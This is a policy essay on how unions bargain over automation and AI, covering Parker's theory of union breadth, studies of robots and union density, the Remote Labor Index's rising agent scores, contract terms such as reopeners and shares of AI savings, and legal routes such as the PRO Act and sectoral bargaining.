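Suppose one union represents everyone in a plant, and a machine threatens a tenth of their jobs. Other members may benefit, because the machine makes their work easier or their employer more competitive. If the leaders accept the machine, or fight it and lose, the union loses the threatened members, and most of those who remain never wanted a fight. Leaders who want to be re-elected therefore tend to accept it. In a union of one occupation, everyone faces the same threat, and accepting the machine could cripple the union.

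Parker compared the typographers with the AFL-CIO and its industrial unions (those that organized whole industries) between 1954 and 1969. The federation's president, George Meany, said in 1956 that "labor welcomes these technological changes". In nine days of congressional hearings the previous year, no labor or management witness had opposed automation. The federation wanted advance consultation, severance pay, retraining and job cuts by attrition. Over time it put less weight on contract terms and more on federal programs, which would cost individual employers much less.

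This comparison is uneven because the AFL-CIO is a federation and, unlike the typographers, did not itself have to accept or refuse a particular machine. Welcoming new technology was therefore easier for it. Parker acknowledges that industrial unions also tend to be larger and to represent less skilled workers, either of which might explain their attitude. The archives show that leaders acted as if their members were divided, but not that members pressed them.

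Some cases in the table do not fit Parker's theory. West Coast longshoremen were a fairly narrow group and sold their work rules anyway. Screenwriters are a single occupation, and according to Litwin their union never sought a ban on tools like ChatGPT. Parker allows for such exceptions, because a narrow union may accept a machine if it expects refusing to be worse. This fairly describes the longshoremen in 1960, who feared government intervention and the loss of freight to trucks, but allowing for such exceptions also makes the theory harder to refute.

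The theory fits better within the newspaper industry. Photoengravers and telegraphers, who had their own unions, stood to gain work from the new typesetting methods. Even among the typographers, members at the *Daily News* worried that the paper was training Linotype operators on the new equipment but not those who set type by hand. In response, the union built some of its unity by opening the training to all its members, insisting on equal wages and barring layoffs that favored one method over another.

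But whether a union fights is a different question from what it wins. Parker's first case is the dockworkers in Rotterdam, who struck over automation in 2016 and got job guarantees into 2020. Las Vegas's Culinary Workers, whose members range from bartenders to housekeepers, settled in 2018 for retraining and advance notice. The dockworkers' union, the narrower of the two, resisted, as the theory predicts, and got the stronger terms.

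American unions' positions on AI fit the theory only partly. Mills Rodrigo's *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (2025) found that unions fairly consistently said AI could raise productivity and benefit society but workers must have a say. By September 2026, *The Labor Movement’s AI Split*, in the free-market think tank magazine City Journal, described a conflict between the building trades and the professional and public-sector unions. The building trades are Parker's example of craft unions, but AI threatens little of their work so far, and its data centers need builders. Members' exposure to AI probably matters more here than how many occupations their union covers.

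### Whether the employer still needs the workers

Whether the employer could operate without the union's members at the time of bargaining predicts the outcome better than the date does. The musicians' union beat the record companies, which still needed its members, but lost to theaters that could replace them with sound projectors. In 1974 the New York typographers lost their veto within weeks after the *Daily News* showed that it could print without them.

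Early bargaining often works because the machines are not yet good enough to run alone, so employers still need the workers. Timing is therefore partly a stand-in for leverage, but leverage can outlast the early period. Dockworkers have kept theirs for six decades after the first container because someone still has to run the cranes. According to *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022), losing leverage also leads fewer workers to join unions, because membership is worth less to them once a strike costs the employer little.

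Competition from ports and companies that a contract does not cover explains why some good terms did not last or reached few people. British cargo went to Felixstowe, which was outside the dock labor scheme. The *Long Island Star-Journal* closed rather than publish under the typographers' veto. Limits on Uber's robotaxis would not bind Waymo. Such competition explains how many jobs remain under a contract better than it explains the terms members get.

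The legal right to bargain matters most for workers with the least bargaining power. Without it, app drivers could not make the companies negotiate, and independent musicians still cannot. Among workers who have the right, it explains little about how they fare. London's printers had recognized unions and were still badly defeated. In Massachusetts, unions persuaded the state to drop a robotaxi plan, and they did most of that work before the drivers' union won certification.

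### Strong unions may simply do well

A more basic objection to any comparison of early and late bargainers is what statisticians call selection. If some unions are strong because their members are hard to replace or willing to strike, they will get clauses sooner than weak unions, since employers have to listen to them, and their clauses will also be better. Early clauses would then go with good outcomes even if the date had no effect.

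Comparing one union's results across several technologies removes part of the problem, because the union's general strength cannot explain why they differ. The musicians' union bargained over sound film, records and streaming, and the screenwriters over home video, the internet and AI, and the results of both varied widely. But a union's strength also changes over time. The screenwriters went into the 2026 talks short of work and with a failing health plan.

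The technology can also weaken the union, so where weak unions and heavy automation occur together, the automation may have come first. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, fell more in regions more exposed to robots. According to IZA World of Labor's *Robots restructuring and union retreat*, this happened mainly because employment moved to less unionized industries, rather than because workers in automated industries quit their unions. Balcázar found a similar effect in the United States between 2004 and 2014, where one more robot per thousand workers in a congressional district was associated with about 700 fewer union members.

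Any list of well-documented cases will also overstate what unions achieve. Dockworkers and Hollywood writers appear in histories, journalism and court records. Workers who asked for a contract clause and didn't get one usually leave little record, and many others never asked.

### Evidence from many workplaces

Statistical studies avoid the bias toward famous cases, but their measures are cruder. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022), in *Robots and Unions*, combined labor force surveys from 27 European countries and the United States for 1998 to 2019. They grouped workers by age, sex and education, tracked each group's averages, and tested whether a rise in robots affected industrial employment differently in countries with high and low union density.

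Industrial employment rose with robots on average, by about 0.7 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers. The gain was smaller where unions were stronger. The model has the form

$$\text{change in industrial employment} = (1.521 - 0.036 \times \text{union density}) \times \text{added robots}$$

with other influences held constant. In a country where 10 percent of employees belong to unions, one more robot per thousand workers goes with a gain of 1.2 points. At 42 percent the gain disappears, and at 60 percent there is a loss of 0.6 points.

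The losses fell on newcomers. For workers under 35, the estimates turn negative at a union density of about 27 percent. Workers aged 35 to 54 saw little change, and graduates gained. Haapanala and colleagues conclude that unions protect members' jobs until retirement at the expense of people trying to get in. The dockworkers' and typographers' agreements had the same effect. In strongly unionized countries, however, unemployment among the least educated stayed low as robots spread, while in weakly unionized countries it started higher and fell.

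Haapanala and colleagues caution that their estimates are not causal, and several became statistically weaker when the researchers used other countries' robot adoption to isolate the effect. The result for young and less educated workers was the most robust. They averaged each country's union density over the whole period, so they could not tell whether a union had bargained before or after robots were introduced.

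German evidence comes closer. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied works councils, which employees may elect in any plant with at least five permanent workers. A council can block a dismissal unless a labor court overrules it, but it does not negotiate wages. The data cover 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. The researchers paired each worker in an adopting plant with a similar worker in a plant without robots. The two plants were in the same industry, and either both had a works council or neither did. The researchers then compared how the two workers fared over the next three years.

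In plants with a council, workers exposed to robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than their counterparts, a gain not seen in plants without one. This is a large effect, since about 12 percent of workers across all the plants had left after three years. The effect on careers was greatest for older workers. Without a council, the chance that a worker aged 55 or over had any job fell by around 3 percentage points after robots arrived. Councils also raised the pay of older workers and those in routine manual jobs by about 3.5 percent, mainly by preventing pay cuts.

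The councils made little difference to retention where replacements were hard to find, because employers already wanted to keep their staff. The leverage explanation applies here too, since scarcity gave workers the leverage that a council would otherwise have provided.

A German summary in Böckler Impuls (2025) reports no difference in how often plants with and without works councils used or introduced robots. Plants with councils bought better robots and trained a larger share of their workers. Their lead in training, normally about 5 percentage points, widened to 14.5 points around the time the robots arrived. Their productivity then grew faster.

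Other researchers disagree about whether unions slow new technology, and the disagreement follows geography to some extent:

- **Slower.** IZA World of Labor's *Unions and investment in intangible capital* reviews evidence that unions reduce research spending in the United States but not in other countries. Park, Lee and colleagues, in *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, found that US public companies invested more cautiously in AI after their workers unionized, especially where employees felt insecure. Once companies did invest, however, AI raised the value of unionized firms more.
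- **Faster.** Kostøl and Svarstad (2023), in *Trade unions and the process of technological change*, found that Norwegian unions raise the relative pay of workers in routine jobs, which makes employers want fewer of them. Burdin and Landini (2020), in *Robots and Worker Voice*, looked at more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found more robots, and more AI tools for data analysis, where employees had representatives. Theirs is a correlation.
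- **In a different direction.** Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2021), in *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation*, argue that unions prefer new products to labor-saving processes. Data from British and Norwegian workplaces support them, since local bargaining led to more product innovation, sometimes along with new technology.

Unions can also shift the harm from automation onto people outside the contract. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* describes a German telecommunications agreement that requires automation to reduce subcontracting before it affects employees. The harm falls on the subcontractors' workers, much as it fell on young job seekers in Haapanala and colleagues' results.

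Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) take the employment findings further. In *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, they argue that American unions win short-run pay gains at the expense of job growth, investment and sometimes the firm's survival. The New York newspapers give that argument some support. The German plants fit it poorly, since productivity grew faster in those with a works council, but a works council, unlike a union, cannot call a strike or hold out for the whole return on a machine.

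None of these researchers measured the effect of timing. Findeisen and colleagues come closest, because they know that the workers had a council when the robots arrived. But they compared plants with a council to plants without one, and a test of timing would need plants where workers elected a council only after the robots came. Plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive, and managers who get along with a council may handle robots better for that reason. Park and colleagues follow firms from before unionization to after it, but they report what happened to investment and company value, not to the workers.

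The most promising data are Canadian. In *When Technology Manages*, Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani used software to read more than 40,000 collective agreements signed between 1993 and 2025, and found clauses on training, safety, notice of displacement and joint governance. Dated agreements could show when each group of workers first won a clause on a given technology. Linking those dates to later employment and pay would let researchers directly compare early and late bargainers, including groups whose history no one has written.

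## AI's speed and the workers without a union

Unions bargaining over containers had time to correct a bad guess. Fourteen years after the first US container ship sailed, containers still carried only about a fifth of West Coast cargo. AI is improving much faster than containers spread, and most of the people whose work it can do have no union.

### A four-year contract and a fast-moving technology

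One measure of the speed uses paid projects instead of exam questions. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

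In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent. The company's page on the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 17.9 percent for the previous version and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On those scores, about half of the thirteen-month rise came with Claude Fable 5.2.

After the rise, letting the software try a project first began to save time. Suppose a design firm has 100 projects that would each take a person 11.5 hours, or 1,150 hours in all. It runs every project through an agent, spends an hour checking each result, and has a person redo the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the firm needs 1,221 hours, more than it would without the software. At 41.3 percent, it needs 775 hours, about a third less. The two methods take the same time at a success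 rate of about 9 percent. The saving would be smaller if the agent succeeded mainly on the shorter projects, and the example leaves out the cost of the software.

The index also leaves out much of what people do at work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor, projects that require dealing with a client, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A score of 41.3 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs.

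Contracts signed over the same period last much longer than thirteen months. The East Coast dockworkers' contract of 2025 and the Hollywood writers' and actors' contracts of 2026 all run to 2030. A union that wrote a clause in October 2025, when the best agent failed on 39 projects out of 40, could reasonably have treated the automation of whole projects as a distant problem.

A long contract has one advantage, which depends on when AI starts to displace many workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to stay low for about another year before AI displaces more people. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, found that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more in a slowdown. Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers during the transition. If that is right, the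 worst time to negotiate over AI will be a recession, when members have poor prospects elsewhere and employers can more easily sit out a strike. A union with good terms that run to 2030 might get through the recession without renegotiating them. The length of the current contracts is a smaller weakness than how few of their AI terms adjust as the technology improves.

### Using AI and being replaced by it

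Surveys give very different figures for AI use at work, mostly because they measure different things. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use it in any function, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest result. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey summarized in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), also estimates how much of the working day people spend using AI.

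| What the survey counts | Share | 2026 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, August |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% | Gallup, August |
| Employees who use it daily | 16% | Gallup, August |
| Business establishments that use it | 25.0% | Census Bureau, latest |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | Tracker, May |
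| Working hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% | Tracker, May |

Business use of AI is growing steadily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not comparable.

The share of work hours in which people use AI is the best guide to how far it has spread, since the spread date depends on the share of work done with a technology. That share is 6.3 percent, so a clause signed now would still be early for American workers as a whole. But AI use varies widely by sector. Gallup finds that 44 percent of employees in technology use AI daily, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services, against 8 to 17 percent in the other sectors it tracks. The time saved is even less evenly spread. Lazer,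 Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 9 percent of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved.

Workers can also use AI without being replaced by it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66 percent of the firms using AI did so only to help people with their tasks. Only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, but firms that used AI in more of their business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have cut jobs. Workers' own use of AI had no clear link to cuts once those two factors were taken into account. A company rebuilding its billing department around software is therefore a better warning sign of job cuts than an accountant asking a chatbot to draft emails.

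Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. As Lichtenberg points out, the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink by attrition. It may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, a drop that changes in AI's capabilities can't explain.

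So far the damage has shown up mostly in weak hiring. In September 2026 employers laid off 1 percent of their workers, a low rate, but hires equaled only 3.4 percent of employment. A job guarantee that allows attrition does nothing for the people an employer never hires. Young workers bore most of the harm from robots in strongly unionized countries too.

### Terms that could keep pace

A union could ask for the right to reopen a contract's AI clause when a measurable event occurs. Without that right, neither side has to renegotiate the contract's terms before it expires. A reopener restores the duty to bargain over that clause, but it gives the union leverage only if the contract also includes an exception to the no-strike clause or a right to arbitration.

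Choosing what should trigger a reopening is harder than agreeing on the principle. Neither side controls a benchmark such as the Remote Labor Index, but it may have little to do with the members' jobs. The employer's own records fit the jobs better, but the union would need a right to audit them. For example, a call-center contract might reopen once company records show that software resolves 10 percent of calls without a person. Hollywood's writers already have something similar to this audit right for streaming figures. The simplest trigger is a fixed interval, such as every twelve months, because neither side can dispute whether it has passed.

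Existing AI terms come close to this but fall short. A studio that licenses scripts to train AI must meet with the writers' union if asked but doesn't have to agree to anything. Kaiser Permanente's addendum on joint committees with three unions expires after a few months, which brings the parties back to bargaining quickly but also gives management an early chance to drop the committees.

Advance notice is more common. Postal workers and East Coast dockworkers have a right to be consulted while the employer is still planning a purchase. This works for a crane, which takes years to order and install. But AI features can arrive in an update to software the employer already has, or an employee can open a chatbot in a browser. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. Requiring notice before an employer turns on an AI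 feature or makes it part of anyone's job would cover more of these cases than requiring notice before a purchase.

A share of the gains also adjusts automatically, unlike a fixed sum. Suppose a unit has a payroll of $10 million and AI saves 2.2 percent of its hours, the tracker's national figure. The saving is worth $220,000 a year. The union could take a flat $110,000 a year or half of whatever AI saves. The two are equal in the first year. If AI saves 20 percent of hours by the third year, the flat sum is still $110,000, but the half share is $1 million. West Coast dockworkers took a fixed sum in 1960, and most of the savings went to their employers.

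Measuring the saving is difficult. The two sides could record how much the unit produces per hour before AI arrives and count any later improvement as the saving, which is how Keesling estimated the savings on the docks. Employers would object, with some reason, that new equipment and better training also raise output. A share of revenue avoids that dispute, but the two sides would then have to agree on which revenue counts. The studios used that ambiguity to cut writers' home video payments by four fifths. The workers' share also has to leave the employer a reason to buy the software. New York's typographers claimed all the direct savings from outside tape in 1965, and the newspapers had little reason to use it.

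Few existing AI clauses include a percentage. One exception is the singers' contract with the record labels, under which a percentage royalty is paid into a fund when a label releases a song with a wholly synthetic voice.

Unions can negotiate minimum staffing rules without predicting what AI will be able to do. Under such rules, a college course must have an instructor and a television series in production must keep two writers, however good the software gets. The rules keep protecting jobs as AI improves, so they cost the employer more each year. This is probably why unions have won them mostly where the employer still could not operate without union members.

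### Who has a contract to put them in

Most exposed workers have no union contract that could include these terms. Only 5.9 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2025. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* cites Brookings Institution research showing that the sectors most exposed to AI also have disproportionately low unionization. The three sectors where Gallup finds the most daily AI use fit that pattern. In finance and in professional and technical services, only a few percent of workers are union members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The main exceptions are the public sector, where about a third of workers belong to a union, and entertainment.

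Union contracts do not always cover automated management or monitoring. About 38 percent of the union members Hertel-Fernandez surveyed knew of a term in their contract that did, which works out to about 4 percent of all American wage and salary workers.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work done by people who are especially badly placed to bargain. Freelancers on Upwork are generally independent contractors, so they face the same legal barriers to joint bargaining as independent musicians. Their clients can also switch to software one project at a time, without dismissing anybody.

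Workers who organize now will probably wait more than a year for a contract. Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that new unions took an average of 465 days to sign their first contract, not counting unions that never signed one. At that pace, workers who unionized when the Remote Labor Index came out at the end of October 2025 would sign in February 2027. The best score on the index has risen more than sixteenfold since it came out. The employer has to keep pay and conditions unchanged during the talks, but it risks little by drawing them out.

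### Changing the timing by law

Unions and their allies have proposed several laws that would make bargaining happen sooner. The best known is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2020 and 2021 but the Senate never passed. The bill would raise penalties for employers that break labor law and set a timetable for first contracts. After 90 days of talks, either side could ask for a mediator, and if another 30 days produced no agreement, arbitrators would write the contract. That contract would bind both sides for two years, so workers could bargain again over AI much sooner than under a four-year deal.

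The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, recommends the bill. It argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and displacement. The arbitration step would help new unions most, but as Ontario's hospital staff found, arbitration might not get them strong AI clauses. Arbitrators tend to copy what other employers have accepted, so the early clauses in Hollywood and on the docks could matter to workers who never took part in those talks.

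It is unclear whether the PRO Act can pass. *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act*, an In These Times article by two labor activists, urges the Democratic Congress elected in November 2026 to take it up. The bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Rhinehart (2026), a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, notes that Republicans have repeatedly blocked such bills. The first-contract timetable may have a better chance on its own, because Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill with a similar timetable in 2025.

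Sectoral bargaining would reach workers who have no union at their own workplace. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* defines it as one or more unions bargaining with several employers for standards that bind a whole industry or region. Bernstein, Glass and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Sectoral Bargaining for U.S. Workers*, estimate that it could more than double the share of American workers covered by a collective agreement. Unions now represent 11.2 percent of workers, so most would still have no agreement.

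The case for sectoral bargaining over AI rests largely on competition. American Compass, a conservative think tank, argues that unionized companies avoid bargaining over new technology because their rivals would not be bound by the result, and that many unions then become hostile to the technology. An industry-wide agreement binds domestic rivals too. In *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, an October 2026 report for the Center for American Progress, Aurelia Glass argues that past transitions show high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers. British dockers, almost all of them organized, lost cargo to a port outside their scheme.

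Federal law is the main obstacle. Courts read the National Labor Relations Act as barring states from setting up rival bargaining systems for the workers it covers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a November 2026 brief by Patrick Oakford, recommends that Congress lift that bar for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies, so that states could pass their own laws. The proposal is narrower than the PRO Act, but Congress would still have to pass it.

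States can already give bargaining rights to workers whom federal labor law excludes, as Massachusetts did for ride-hailing drivers. In July 2026, Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) published model laws that states can adopt. The center calls bargaining with one employer at a time "ill-positioned" for industry-wide problems such as automation and AI. A state could in principle cover freelance illustrators, although many of their clients and competitors are elsewhere.

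For workers covered by federal labor law, states have turned to standards boards. OnLabor describes these as bodies of worker, employer and government representatives that set minimum terms for an industry without the state creating a bargaining system. Minnesota has one for nursing homes and California has one for fast food, though California's has stalled. A board could require notice of AI tools or human review of dismissals in every nursing home in the state. But workers cannot strike to influence its decisions, and their representatives can be outvoted.

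None of these routes is fast. Ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts still had no contract two years after voters approved their law. If a similar law for customer-service workers passed in 2027, their first AI clause might come in 2029 or later.

### What German works councils can do

German works councils face less of a timing problem because their rights do not depend on a clause about a particular technology. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces equipment that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, and German courts apply this rule to most software that records who did what. If the two sides disagree, a committee with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* identifies a second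 source of leverage, a data protection law dating from 1978 that limits what employers may collect about their staff.

German works councils' rights have gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company could not see the data and so could not use it to monitor them. Councils also have much more power over monitoring than over staffing levels. When a company plans a large job cut, the council can demand compensation for those affected, but it cannot forbid the cut.

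There is good evidence on how works councils affect workers when employers adopt robots, but little on AI. Findeisen and colleagues found that councils helped workers keep their jobs when robots arrived. But robots are large purchases that managers plan well ahead, and a council that meets every few weeks may find it harder to keep up with AI software that changes monthly.

An American employer that copied the system in a non-union plant could be breaking the law. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to set up or dominate a body that deals with them over working conditions. Congress wrote that rule to stop companies from creating unions they controlled. Congress would have to change the law to let non-union workers have councils, and unions have historically opposed loosening the rule.

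### The case against

Business groups' first objection is that stronger bargaining would slow AI adoption and make American companies less competitive. Leadership Now's *Business Plan for America* argues that only innovation and productivity growth can raise wages and lower costs, so policy should encourage companies to adopt technology. Some U.S. evidence supports the concern about adoption, because unionized companies there invested more cautiously in AI, but the German robot data suggest the opposite.

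This objection is stronger when the work can move. A nursing home in Minneapolis cannot relocate to avoid a state's rules on AI, and an industry-wide standard puts its local rivals under the same rules. But a bookkeeping firm in Minneapolis competes with firms in other states and countries that could use AI without following those rules. Sectoral bargaining therefore protects workers best in local services, while much of the work most exposed to AI is computer work that can be done from anywhere. A standard for that work would have to be national, and even then it would not bind firms abroad.

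Employer-side lawyers also object to who gets to decide. MacDonald (2026), in *Politics, Preemption, Minimum Labor Standards*, argues that industry councils and similar state laws erode the federal system, in which workers at each workplace choose whether to have a union. LRI Online's *The Sectoral Bargaining Movement Is Growing* (2026) attacks the Harvard model laws as ready-made templates for organized labor. Under such laws, workers who would have voted against a union do end up with terms they had little part in choosing. But the same is true of a minimum wage, and under the federal system 94 percent of private-sector workers now don't belong to a union, including many who would like to.

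The third objection is that rules written now will soon be wrong. A clause requiring a person to do every project from start to finish would not have slowed the design firm in October 2025, when letting the software try first wasted time. By November 2026, the same clause would have added 375 hours of work to every 100 projects. An employer has good reason to fear signing such a clause for four years, and a union has equally good reason to want it before the extra hours become apparent. Clients would also pay more if the firm passed on the expense.

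AI may also affect jobs less than the proposals assume. Lichtenberg's article on the missing layoffs cites the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology". Narayanan expects people to do more checking and supervising around a smaller core of tasks. If layoffs are rare, a severance clause would cost employers little. A requirement to consult over every new tool would cost the same whether or not anyone lost a job, and would burden small firms most.

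Uncertainty is not clearly a reason to wait. Leadership Now's own principles include the line "Uncertainty is no excuse for paralysis", and the group wants reforms to be tested, measured and adjusted quickly. It had training and job creation in mind, but a two-year contract, or a clause that reopens every twelve months, would apply the same approach to bargaining. Employers and unions would have the same chance to change a rule that had turned out badly.
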